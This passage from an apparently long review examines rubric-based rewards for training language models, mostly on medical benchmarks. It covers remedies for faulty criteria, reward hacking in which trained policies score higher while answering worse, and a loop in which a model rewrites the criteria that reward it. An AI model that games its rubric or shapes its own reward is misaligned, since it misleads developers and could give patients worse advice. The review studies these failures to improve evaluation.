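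The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that correspond to phases of care. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which names something that voids the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. The table shows the results of ProRubric and several alternatives for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

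| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Regrouping the criteria without changing a word recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, showing that the way points combine matters. But every trained policy in the table still ended well below the untrained model. Training the model to imitate RubricHub's example responses gave a higher appropriateness than any of them, at 66.3, though its score on medical exam questions fell by almost six points. The harm did not appear everywhere, since two judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy almost every time for creative and other writing.

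### What would these remedies do to a wrong criterion?

None of the remedies is designed to correct wrong criteria, and some, such as all-or-nothing grouping, could make them more influential. In the 20-criterion model with points added up, a wrong criterion is worth 5% of the reward. With four groups of five, it decides a quarter of the reward for any response that meets the group's other four criteria. If the policy meets each correct criterion 99% of the time and the wrong one half the time, the group with the wrong criterion accounts for 64% of the reward differences, compared with 57% for the wrong criterion alone when points are added up. If the policy meets each correct criterion 95% of the time instead, the shares are 31% and 22%. ProRubric might avoid some of this, because a language model rewrites each group as a single description and could soften an odd criterion.

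As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, using the same selection for every response in a group. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. This slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

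For a wrong criterion, dropout works like a shorter training run. Suppose a group's responses differ only on the wrong criterion. When dropout removes that criterion, the responses tie and the policy learns nothing from them. When dropout keeps it, GRPO's standardisation gives the same advantages as it would without dropout. Dropping half the criteria therefore halves the number of groups that reinforce the mistake, and training for twice as long restores the original number.

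Near-duplicate criteria weaken even that protection. If dropout removes each criterion independently half the time, two criteria that reward the same thing both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues offer a variant that drops similar criteria together, which would remove both of the haemophilia rubric's phone-call criteria half the time.

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, has the judge score each criterion three times, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. The response gets the lowest of the three scores. Between stages of training, MetaRubric also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails and rewrites unclear criteria. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, by 6.0 to 20.4 points and HealthBench-Hard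 scores by 2.5 to 3.2 points.

When a criterion is false, this method's evidence score could help, because a judge that knows the required statement is false can refuse credit to every response, and then the criterion creates no reward differences. The change in weights could hurt, because if good responses fail the criterion, the method treats that as a weakness in the policy and gives the criterion's whole group more weight, within limits that keep minor criteria below major ones. The rewriting step can't repair the error, since it must preserve the original meaning.

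*RuACT* (2026) describes a remedy for criteria that don't distinguish between responses, which make up 60.88% of the cases it examined. If every response meets a criterion, the method splits it into finer ones. If none does, the method shows the policy the rubric and trains it to imitate the resulting response, provided that response outscores all the ordinary ones. Under plain GRPO, the mistyped criterion that rewards aspirin in haemophilia is harmless because no response earns its points. With RuACT, the policy might recommend aspirin because the rubric asked for it, earn the highest score and then be trained to imitate that response.

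### Rubrics made wrong on purpose

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) in which training on negated rubrics lowered scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did only moderate harm. A negated criterion asks for the opposite of the original, so a response might earn points for not telling a patient to call for help. The 23.4 appears to be the HealthBench score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, which would mean the policy lost most of the ability it started with.

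Gupta and Joshi relate this to J, the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong answers. A negated rubric has a negative J, which predicts collapse, and an incomplete one has a small but positive J. The experiment is good evidence that a policy will follow a rubric even when this leads to very bad answers, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary expert errors. If a fraction e of equally weighted criteria are reversed, the average J is 1 − 2e, which is 0.9 when 5% are reversed and reaches zero only when half are. The paper's method also shows the policy the rubric during part of training and gradually withdraws it. The policy may therefore have received the negated criteria as instructions as well as through the reward, which would not happen in a normal training run.

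Gunjal and colleagues measured the effect of missing criteria by training Qwen2.5-7B on HealthBench prompts with rubrics written by the model o3-mini. The policy scored 37.2% on held-out conversations when trained with all the criteria and 34.9% when trained with only the essential ones. They also compared rubrics that o3-mini had written with and without a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report scores of 35.9 and 32.0, respectively. A reference answer lets the writer check facts, so the rubrics written without one probably contained more false criteria. But nobody counted the false criteria, and those rubrics may also have left more out.

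### Expert rubrics that improved a policy

Some studies report large and lasting gains. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) used prompts and rubrics that human experts wrote from scratch, with 10 to 40 criteria per rubric. A second expert reviewed every rubric, and the writers tested each criterion on the judge before training. The tasks were mostly business writing, scheduling and similar office work. The authors work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

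After training on about 900 of these prompts, Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of the criteria on held-out prompts, up from 57.9% and almost level with a 235-billion-parameter model without this training. It also improved on two tests by other organisations, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. In a second experiment, GLM 4.6, which has 355 billion parameters, was trained on tasks set in a simulated company. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on three outside tests of tool use rose by between 4.5 and 7.4 points.

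Those outside tests are the strongest evidence, because other people wrote them and the policy couldn't have learned their quirks during training. The check for reward hacking was weaker. Mehta and colleagues read a sample of responses from before and after training and saw no systematic decline in quality. But they did not ask judges to compare the two sets without the rubric, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues found their reversal. The figures for the 4-billion-parameter policy also come from a single training run.

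The rubrics may have few false criteria, since anyone can check a criterion about a schedule against the prompt. Stronger models would be a harder test of the rubrics. The best model on the public version of the benchmark meets every criterion on 40.4% of tasks, which average about 21 criteria. If its misses are independent, it meets about 96% of criteria. If 2% of the criteria were impossible for a correct response to meet, about a third of the tasks would contain at least one. Flawed criteria could therefore explain an unknown share of the roughly 60% of tasks on which the model misses a criterion.

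In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) needed far less expert time. At the investment firm Vanguard, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's intent, keeping key names and numbers, being specific, and being well formed. They checked the resulting scores against experts' labels before training. The reward combined these criteria with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

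When the policy was trained on expert criteria as well as the mechanical measure, the right document appeared in the top three results 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% for both a policy trained on the mechanical measure alone and the user's original question. Two judges that never saw the rubric also rated the final answers higher, at 0.755 against 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1. These gains are small but consistent across the settings tested. The expert criteria changed what the policy learned but hardly changed how often it had something to learn from, since rewards differed within 41.4% of groups without them and about 44% with them.

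### Which faults do these studies isolate?

| Study | Who wrote the training rubrics | Policy size (parameters) | Fault it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Language models | 7 billion, with one setting repeated at 14 and 32 billion | Judge error, and separately what rubrics leave out |
| Yang and colleagues | Language models | 1.7 to 8 billion | Mainly judge error |
| Fan and Yoon | Physicians, for the HealthBench runs | 8 billion in those runs | Judge error mixed with vague criteria |
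| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Language models | 4 and 8 billion | How points combine |
| *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* | Researchers altered existing rubrics | Apparently 7 billion | Reversed criteria and missing criteria |
| Gunjal and colleagues | A language model | 7 billion | Missing criteria |
| Mehta and colleagues | Human experts | 4 billion and 355 billion | None |
| Bansal and colleagues | Researchers, from experts' explanations | 1.7 billion | None |

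No study in the table used criteria known to be wrong to train a policy stronger than the rubric's writers. The only experiment with deliberately wrong criteria used reversed criteria and a small model. The only very large policy was trained on expert rubrics that its developers believed were sound, and it still failed most of its tasks after training. Gupta and Joshi's survey does not fill this gap because it covers few large policies.

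The closest evidence from large models is Zhu and Kang's experiment with human errors in database answer keys, but there a wrong key made the whole reward wrong. In a rubric with some wrong criteria, the correct ones would still have pushed the policy towards a good response.

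## How can wrong criteria be found and corrected?

Rechecking every HealthBench criterion once would take about 185 reviews from each of the physicians who wrote them. Checks that take less work can narrow the search first. Comparing criteria with what happened to real patients takes the most work, so it can cover only a few of them.

### Asking a model to read the rubric

The cheapest check is to give a language model the prompt and its rubric and ask what is wrong. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tried this on HealthBench Professional, using five models and the RIFT list of rubric faults. The models agreed well on whether responses met criteria (kappa 0.74 to 0.88) but barely agreed on which criteria were faulty (0.08 to 0.30). By majority vote, they called 55.9% of the criteria, about 630, misaligned or too rigid. That is far too many to send to physicians, given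 that the guideline audit found 28 contradictions.

Models are better at finding faults that can be detected without outside knowledge. When GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese version of HealthBench, it made five requests for human review, three of which concerned real defects in the original or the translation. According to Hisada and colleagues, it could find inconsistencies within a rubric, but only the physicians noticed criteria that were clinically redundant or too specific.

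Correcting a fault automatically is also risky, because a change in scores doesn't show that the new criterion is better. Dixit and Hosseini split criteria of the form "at least one of the following" into separate items, divided the points among them and regraded the same responses. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points in the affected conversations. They acknowledge that the physician who wrote a criterion may have intended its original wording.

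### Tying each criterion to a dated source

Most criteria don't record the evidence behind them, so nobody knows which ones to recheck when a guideline changes. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead generates criteria with citations, using a fixed collection of documents. The collection contains version 3.2025 of a US guideline on non-small-cell lung cancer and the sources found by following its citations back three steps. For each question, an AI agent specifies the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. It searches guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomised trials and weaker studies, and writes the criteria. This produced 1,691 criteria for 92 questions.

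The automated system agreed with five senior clinicians 90% of the time (kappa 0.77). Because this was a check of the scoring, it is mainly evidence that the judge is reliable. Chen and colleagues still consider human validation essential.

The collection excludes later papers that cite the guideline or its sources, so it could not include a trial that overturned a recommendation. The date shows how old a criterion is, but not whether it is still correct. GAPS also gives zero to any response that makes a "critical" error, such as recommending a contraindicated drug. If later evidence showed that the drug was safe, a response recommending it would still get zero.

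Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, leave decisions about the criteria to physicians. Each criterion that makes a medical claim links to a particular version of a document, the supporting passage, and the conditions under which it applies, such as the patient's age and the type of test. An AI agent checks the criterion against a library of about 40,000 documents and reports whether the evidence supports it, is insufficient, or doesn't fit the case. Physicians then revise the criterion until the chain of evidence is complete.

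Checking that a citation applies to the case matters because a real citation can still be used to support wrong advice. In the statin example, Kaul and Khurshid point out that OpenEvidence relied on a condition in the 2018 guideline that didn't cover the patient, who was three years too young.

With such links, a developer can list every criterion that depends on a superseded guideline and recheck only those. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried this with successive versions.

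Grounding criteria in sources can also create new faults. In one set of criteria for real laboratory cases, about a quarter require the response to state the relevant rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts ask only for an interpretation of the case. The ten models tested earned an average of 16.5% of these points. A response could lose them even if it interpreted the case correctly or relied on an equivalent international guideline.

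Above all, a criterion linked to a guideline inherits the guideline's mistakes. Kaul and Khurshid also point out that under US malpractice law, following a guideline can protect a physician, but departing from one is not in itself malpractice. An answer based on guidelines may therefore be easy to defend without being the best one for the patient.

### Using strong models as an alarm

If several separately developed models all contradict an expert's reference answer, the reference is worth rechecking. In the physics re-grading, only 12 of one model's 250 failures were due to its own errors. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on spreadsheet tasks, such as finding and repairing errors in a financial workbook. The benchmark's own checker compares each submission with a reference workbook cell by cell.

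In RubricCraft, a judge grades one or more attempts at a task on every criterion in a rubric and cites its evidence. Another model looks for criteria that penalise valid work, give every attempt the same verdict or can't be judged. It also looks for differences between attempts that no criterion covers, and estimates how much each fault affects the score. A third model edits the rubric, and the process repeats until the remaining faults are small. This took an average of 13.9 model requests per task. Models wrote nearly all the rubrics, so the closest thing in the study to expert criteria is the references, which the researchers assume experts built and checked.

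Hasanbeig and colleagues used two processes to repair the same starting rubrics for 259 tasks. The first used a single attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol and changed 30 rubrics. The second used attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 and changed 29 rubrics, including 20 that the first process had accepted.

AI reviewers audited 19 of those 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, four to be regressions and four to be neutral. They also found that the reference workbook was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks (58%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 77%), so checking tasks where strong models disagree seems to find errors much more often than checking at random. The 58% rate applies only to these selected tasks. The 11 faulty references are about 4% of all 259 tasks, and the other tasks may contain more.

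Hasanbeig and colleagues then graded GPT-6 Astra's outputs on 242 tasks, three times with each kind of rubric. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the target cells matched the reference.

| Rubric | Wrong outputs passed | Verdicts that changed between gradings |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the task and source workbook only | 47.3% | 7.4% |
| RubricCraft's first draft | 32.7% | 6.2% |
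| Repaired with one model's attempt | 32.1% | 9.1% |
| Repaired with three models' attempts | 40.6% | 9.5% |

Repair with one attempt made little difference. Most of the improvement was already in the first draft, which RubricCraft writes with access to the changes between the original workbook and the reference. Repair with three models looks harmful, but the comparison counts any output that differs from the reference as wrong, and the reference may itself be wrong. Some of the extra passes went to outputs that were right where the reference was wrong. Others were real regressions, including some in which the rubric came to accept a mistake all three models had made.

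The three-model repairs raised the share of required fixes that the rubric covered from 38.5% to 48.6% on the 27 tasks where they could be compared with the benchmark's requirements. Across all three models' outputs on the 259 tasks, the rubrics repaired with one attempt passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for the simple rubrics. These repaired rubrics failed none of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's checker accepted, while the simple rubrics failed 2.6%.

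The checker was often too strict. One task asked the model to replace typed-in numbers with formulas where appropriate. The model replaced 0.053 with a link to a cell containing the same value, but the checker counted the link as a mismatch, the first of 46 it listed when it failed the submission. RubricCraft's rubric gave the same submission full marks.

This kind of alarm is less reliable when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each fail a correct criterion 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail about one correct criterion in 1,000. If half of each model's failures are shared by all three, they all fail about 5% of correct criteria, so false alarms could be as common as wrong criteria. Two of the three models in the RubricCraft study came from OpenAI, so their mistakes may overlap.

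Different models can miss the same thing in a medical case. Kaul and Khurshid also gave the case of the 87-year-old with swollen legs to two ChatGPT products for health professionals. Like OpenEvidence, both missed the chain of side effects, and neither recommended cutting her furosemide. A check that flags criteria every model fails would have flagged a criterion rewarding the lower dose, even though that criterion would have been correct. The same check can't catch a wrong criterion that every model satisfies.

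### When a model helps to write its own reward

A model's disagreement with a criterion can flag a possible error, but the process becomes circular if a model also decides how to fix the criterion. Suppose a criterion correctly requires a drug's new dose, but the policy has learned the old one and fails. A close relative of the policy reviews the dispute, makes the same mistake and rewrites the criterion to accept the old dose. The policy's score rises, and training reinforces the error. The score would also rise if a bad criterion were corrected, so a higher score doesn't show that the change was right.

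RubricCraft has parts of this circle, since GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the rubrics, graded the outputs and was one of the models attempting the tasks. Repairs didn't generally inflate scores. Of 39 repairs examined, 12 were followed by a higher score, 13 by a lower one and 14 by no change, but each round used a new attempt, so the repairs may not explain all of the changes. Nobody trained a policy on these rubrics, though. When Zhu and Kang trained one on answer keys made from its own mistakes, its reward rose while its accuracy suffered.

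Evidence for correcting a criterion avoids circularity if it would have been the same whatever the policy's output. One source is a physician who writes down the right advice before seeing the policy's response or the proposed rewrite. The physicists in the re-grading study saw the model's answer first, so their judgments don't fully meet this standard. A passage from a dated source also works if a program can confirm the quotation and a person checks that it applies to the patient. A model from another company provides weaker evidence because it was probably trained on much of the same text.

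Developers can also test the repair process. Software engineers judge a set of tests by planting bugs in a program and counting how many the tests catch, a method that Hasanbeig and colleagues cite as a parallel. Developers could reverse some criteria that experts have firmly established, mix them with the rest, and count how many reversals the process corrects. They could also leave other established criteria intact and count how many the process damages.

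### Where should 500 expert reviews go?

Expert time is limited, so the alarm is mainly useful for choosing which criteria experts review. Suppose a developer has 10,000 criteria worth one point each, of which 500 (5%) are wrong, and can pay for 500 reviews. The developer samples several responses to each prompt from a strong policy and groups the criteria by how those responses score on them. The numbers in the table are hypothetical.

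| How the responses do | Correct criteria | Wrong criteria |
|---|---|---|
| All meet it | 8,500 | 100 |
| Half meet it | 600 | 200 |
| None meets it | 400 | 200 |

The policy loses 1,000 points across all the prompts, counting half a point for each criterion that half the responses meet. Wrong criteria cause 300 of these lost points. If the criteria are independent, wrong ones also cause a quarter of the differences in reward between responses, because they are 200 of the 800 criteria that some responses meet and others don't.

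Assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong criterion and deletes it.

| Criteria reviewed | Wrong criteria found | Wrongly lost points removed | Wrong reward differences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 25 | 15 of 300 (5%) | 5% |
| 500 of the 600 that every response fails | 167 | 167 of 300 (56%) | 0% |
| 500 of the 800 on which responses split | 125 | 63 of 300 (21%) | 63% |

Reviewing the criteria that every response fails finds the most errors and corrects the published score the most. But it doesn't change the current training signal, and a quarter of the reward differences still come from wrong criteria. Reviewing the criteria that some responses pass and others fail reduces that share to 11%. A developer who is about to train on the rubrics should therefore review these criteria first, even though this finds fewer errors.

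This ranking is fairly robust. Even if only 5% of the split criteria were wrong, reviewing 500 of them would find 25 errors, as many as random review, and all 25 would affect training. Points matter too, because a criterion's variance grows with the square of its points. If half the split criteria were worth 10 points and half were worth five, reviewing the 10-point ones first would remove 85% of the variance from wrong criteria, instead of 63%.

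The main practical problem is judge noise, which makes some criteria look split when they aren't. With eight responses per prompt and a judge that flips 1.27% of its verdicts at random, about 900 of the 9,200 criteria that don't split would appear to, more than doubling the list of split criteria. Requiring at least two passing and two failing responses reduces the false splits to about 40 and keeps 93% of the true ones.

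Neither targeted method finds the 100 wrong criteria that every response meets. These may be mistakes that the policy shares with the experts, or ones that it learned in earlier training. Random review finds only about five of these criteria, but it is the only one of the three methods that gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, here 5% plus or minus about two points. The list of criteria on which responses split also changes as the policy learns, since a response may eventually meet a wrong criterion that none met before, so developers would need to redo the list during training.

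### Asking several experts about every criterion

An agreement filter keeps a criterion only if several experts endorse it. Three reviews of each of the 10,000 criteria would cost 60 times the budget in the example. HealthBench keeps the cost down by limiting this check to its consensus criteria, which reuse a small set of general statements.

Suppose each physician independently endorses 94% of correct criteria and half of wrong ones, and the filter requires all three physicians to endorse a criterion. Of the 10,000 criteria, about 7,890 correct ones and 62 wrong ones would survive, so the error rate would fall from 5% to 0.8%. If instead 250 of the wrong criteria repeat something that every physician learned in training, all 250 would pass, and the error rate would fall only to 3.4%. In both cases, the filter would also discard about 1,600 correct criteria.

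Some of the discarded criteria could be the most valuable, such as advice from the only physician who recognised a chain of side effects. The remaining criteria tend to be general. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's consensus criteria, and about 70% were labelled normative, meaning judgments about what a response should do rather than facts or procedures. The models agreed only moderately on these labels.

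*RubricsTree* (2026) trained a policy on patients' conversations from HealthBench's consensus subset because it considered the subset's criteria unambiguous and reliable, although it based the reward on its own rubrics. However, physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a consensus criterion. Strong models also already meet nearly all of these criteria, so a reward made only of them would leave a strong policy little to learn.

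### Checking criteria against patients' outcomes

All of these methods rely on people's opinions or on documents that people wrote. Kaul and Khurshid want evaluations of medical AI to rely more on what happened to patients. They would ask models to predict the results of completed randomised trials. Where no trial exists, they would use patient records that the model hasn't seen to estimate what a trial would have found. A rubric criterion such as "recommends drug A" would become a question about whether similar patients did better on drug A than on the alternative.

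Outcome data can expose mistakes that a whole profession shares. Kaul and Khurshid cite screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer, which randomised trials showed to be less worthwhile than doctors had expected. Filtering criteria by expert agreement would have kept those based on the earlier expectations.

Very few evaluations work this way. Kaul and Khurshid classified 789 language-model studies nominally about treatment and found that 702 (89%) relied on guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 were reusable treatment benchmarks based on real outcomes, and none of those used randomised trials.

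Kaul and Khurshid concede that most databases of patient records are fragmented and not ready for large-scale training, and that the shift they propose could take years. They also concede that trials can be too small, lose patients along the way or enrol people unlike the patient in question. Trials also measure average effects, so a criterion that is right for most patients can be wrong for this one. Kaul and Khurshid think researchers can partly correct for these problems, for example by modelling how a trial's design affected its result. They answer the privacy objection by noting that medical models already train on sensitive records and that treatment effects are usually estimated for groups.

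Running new trials for individual criteria would be impractical. A trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to have the usual 80% probability of detecting a fall in the heart attack rate from 10% to 8%. Many criteria, such as those on tone or on whether to ask a follow-up question, also have no outcome to check, and Kaul and Khurshid accept that people should judge qualities such as empathy. Outcome data would be most useful for treatment recommendations that recur in many rubrics, because the results of one existing trial could correct hundreds of criteria.
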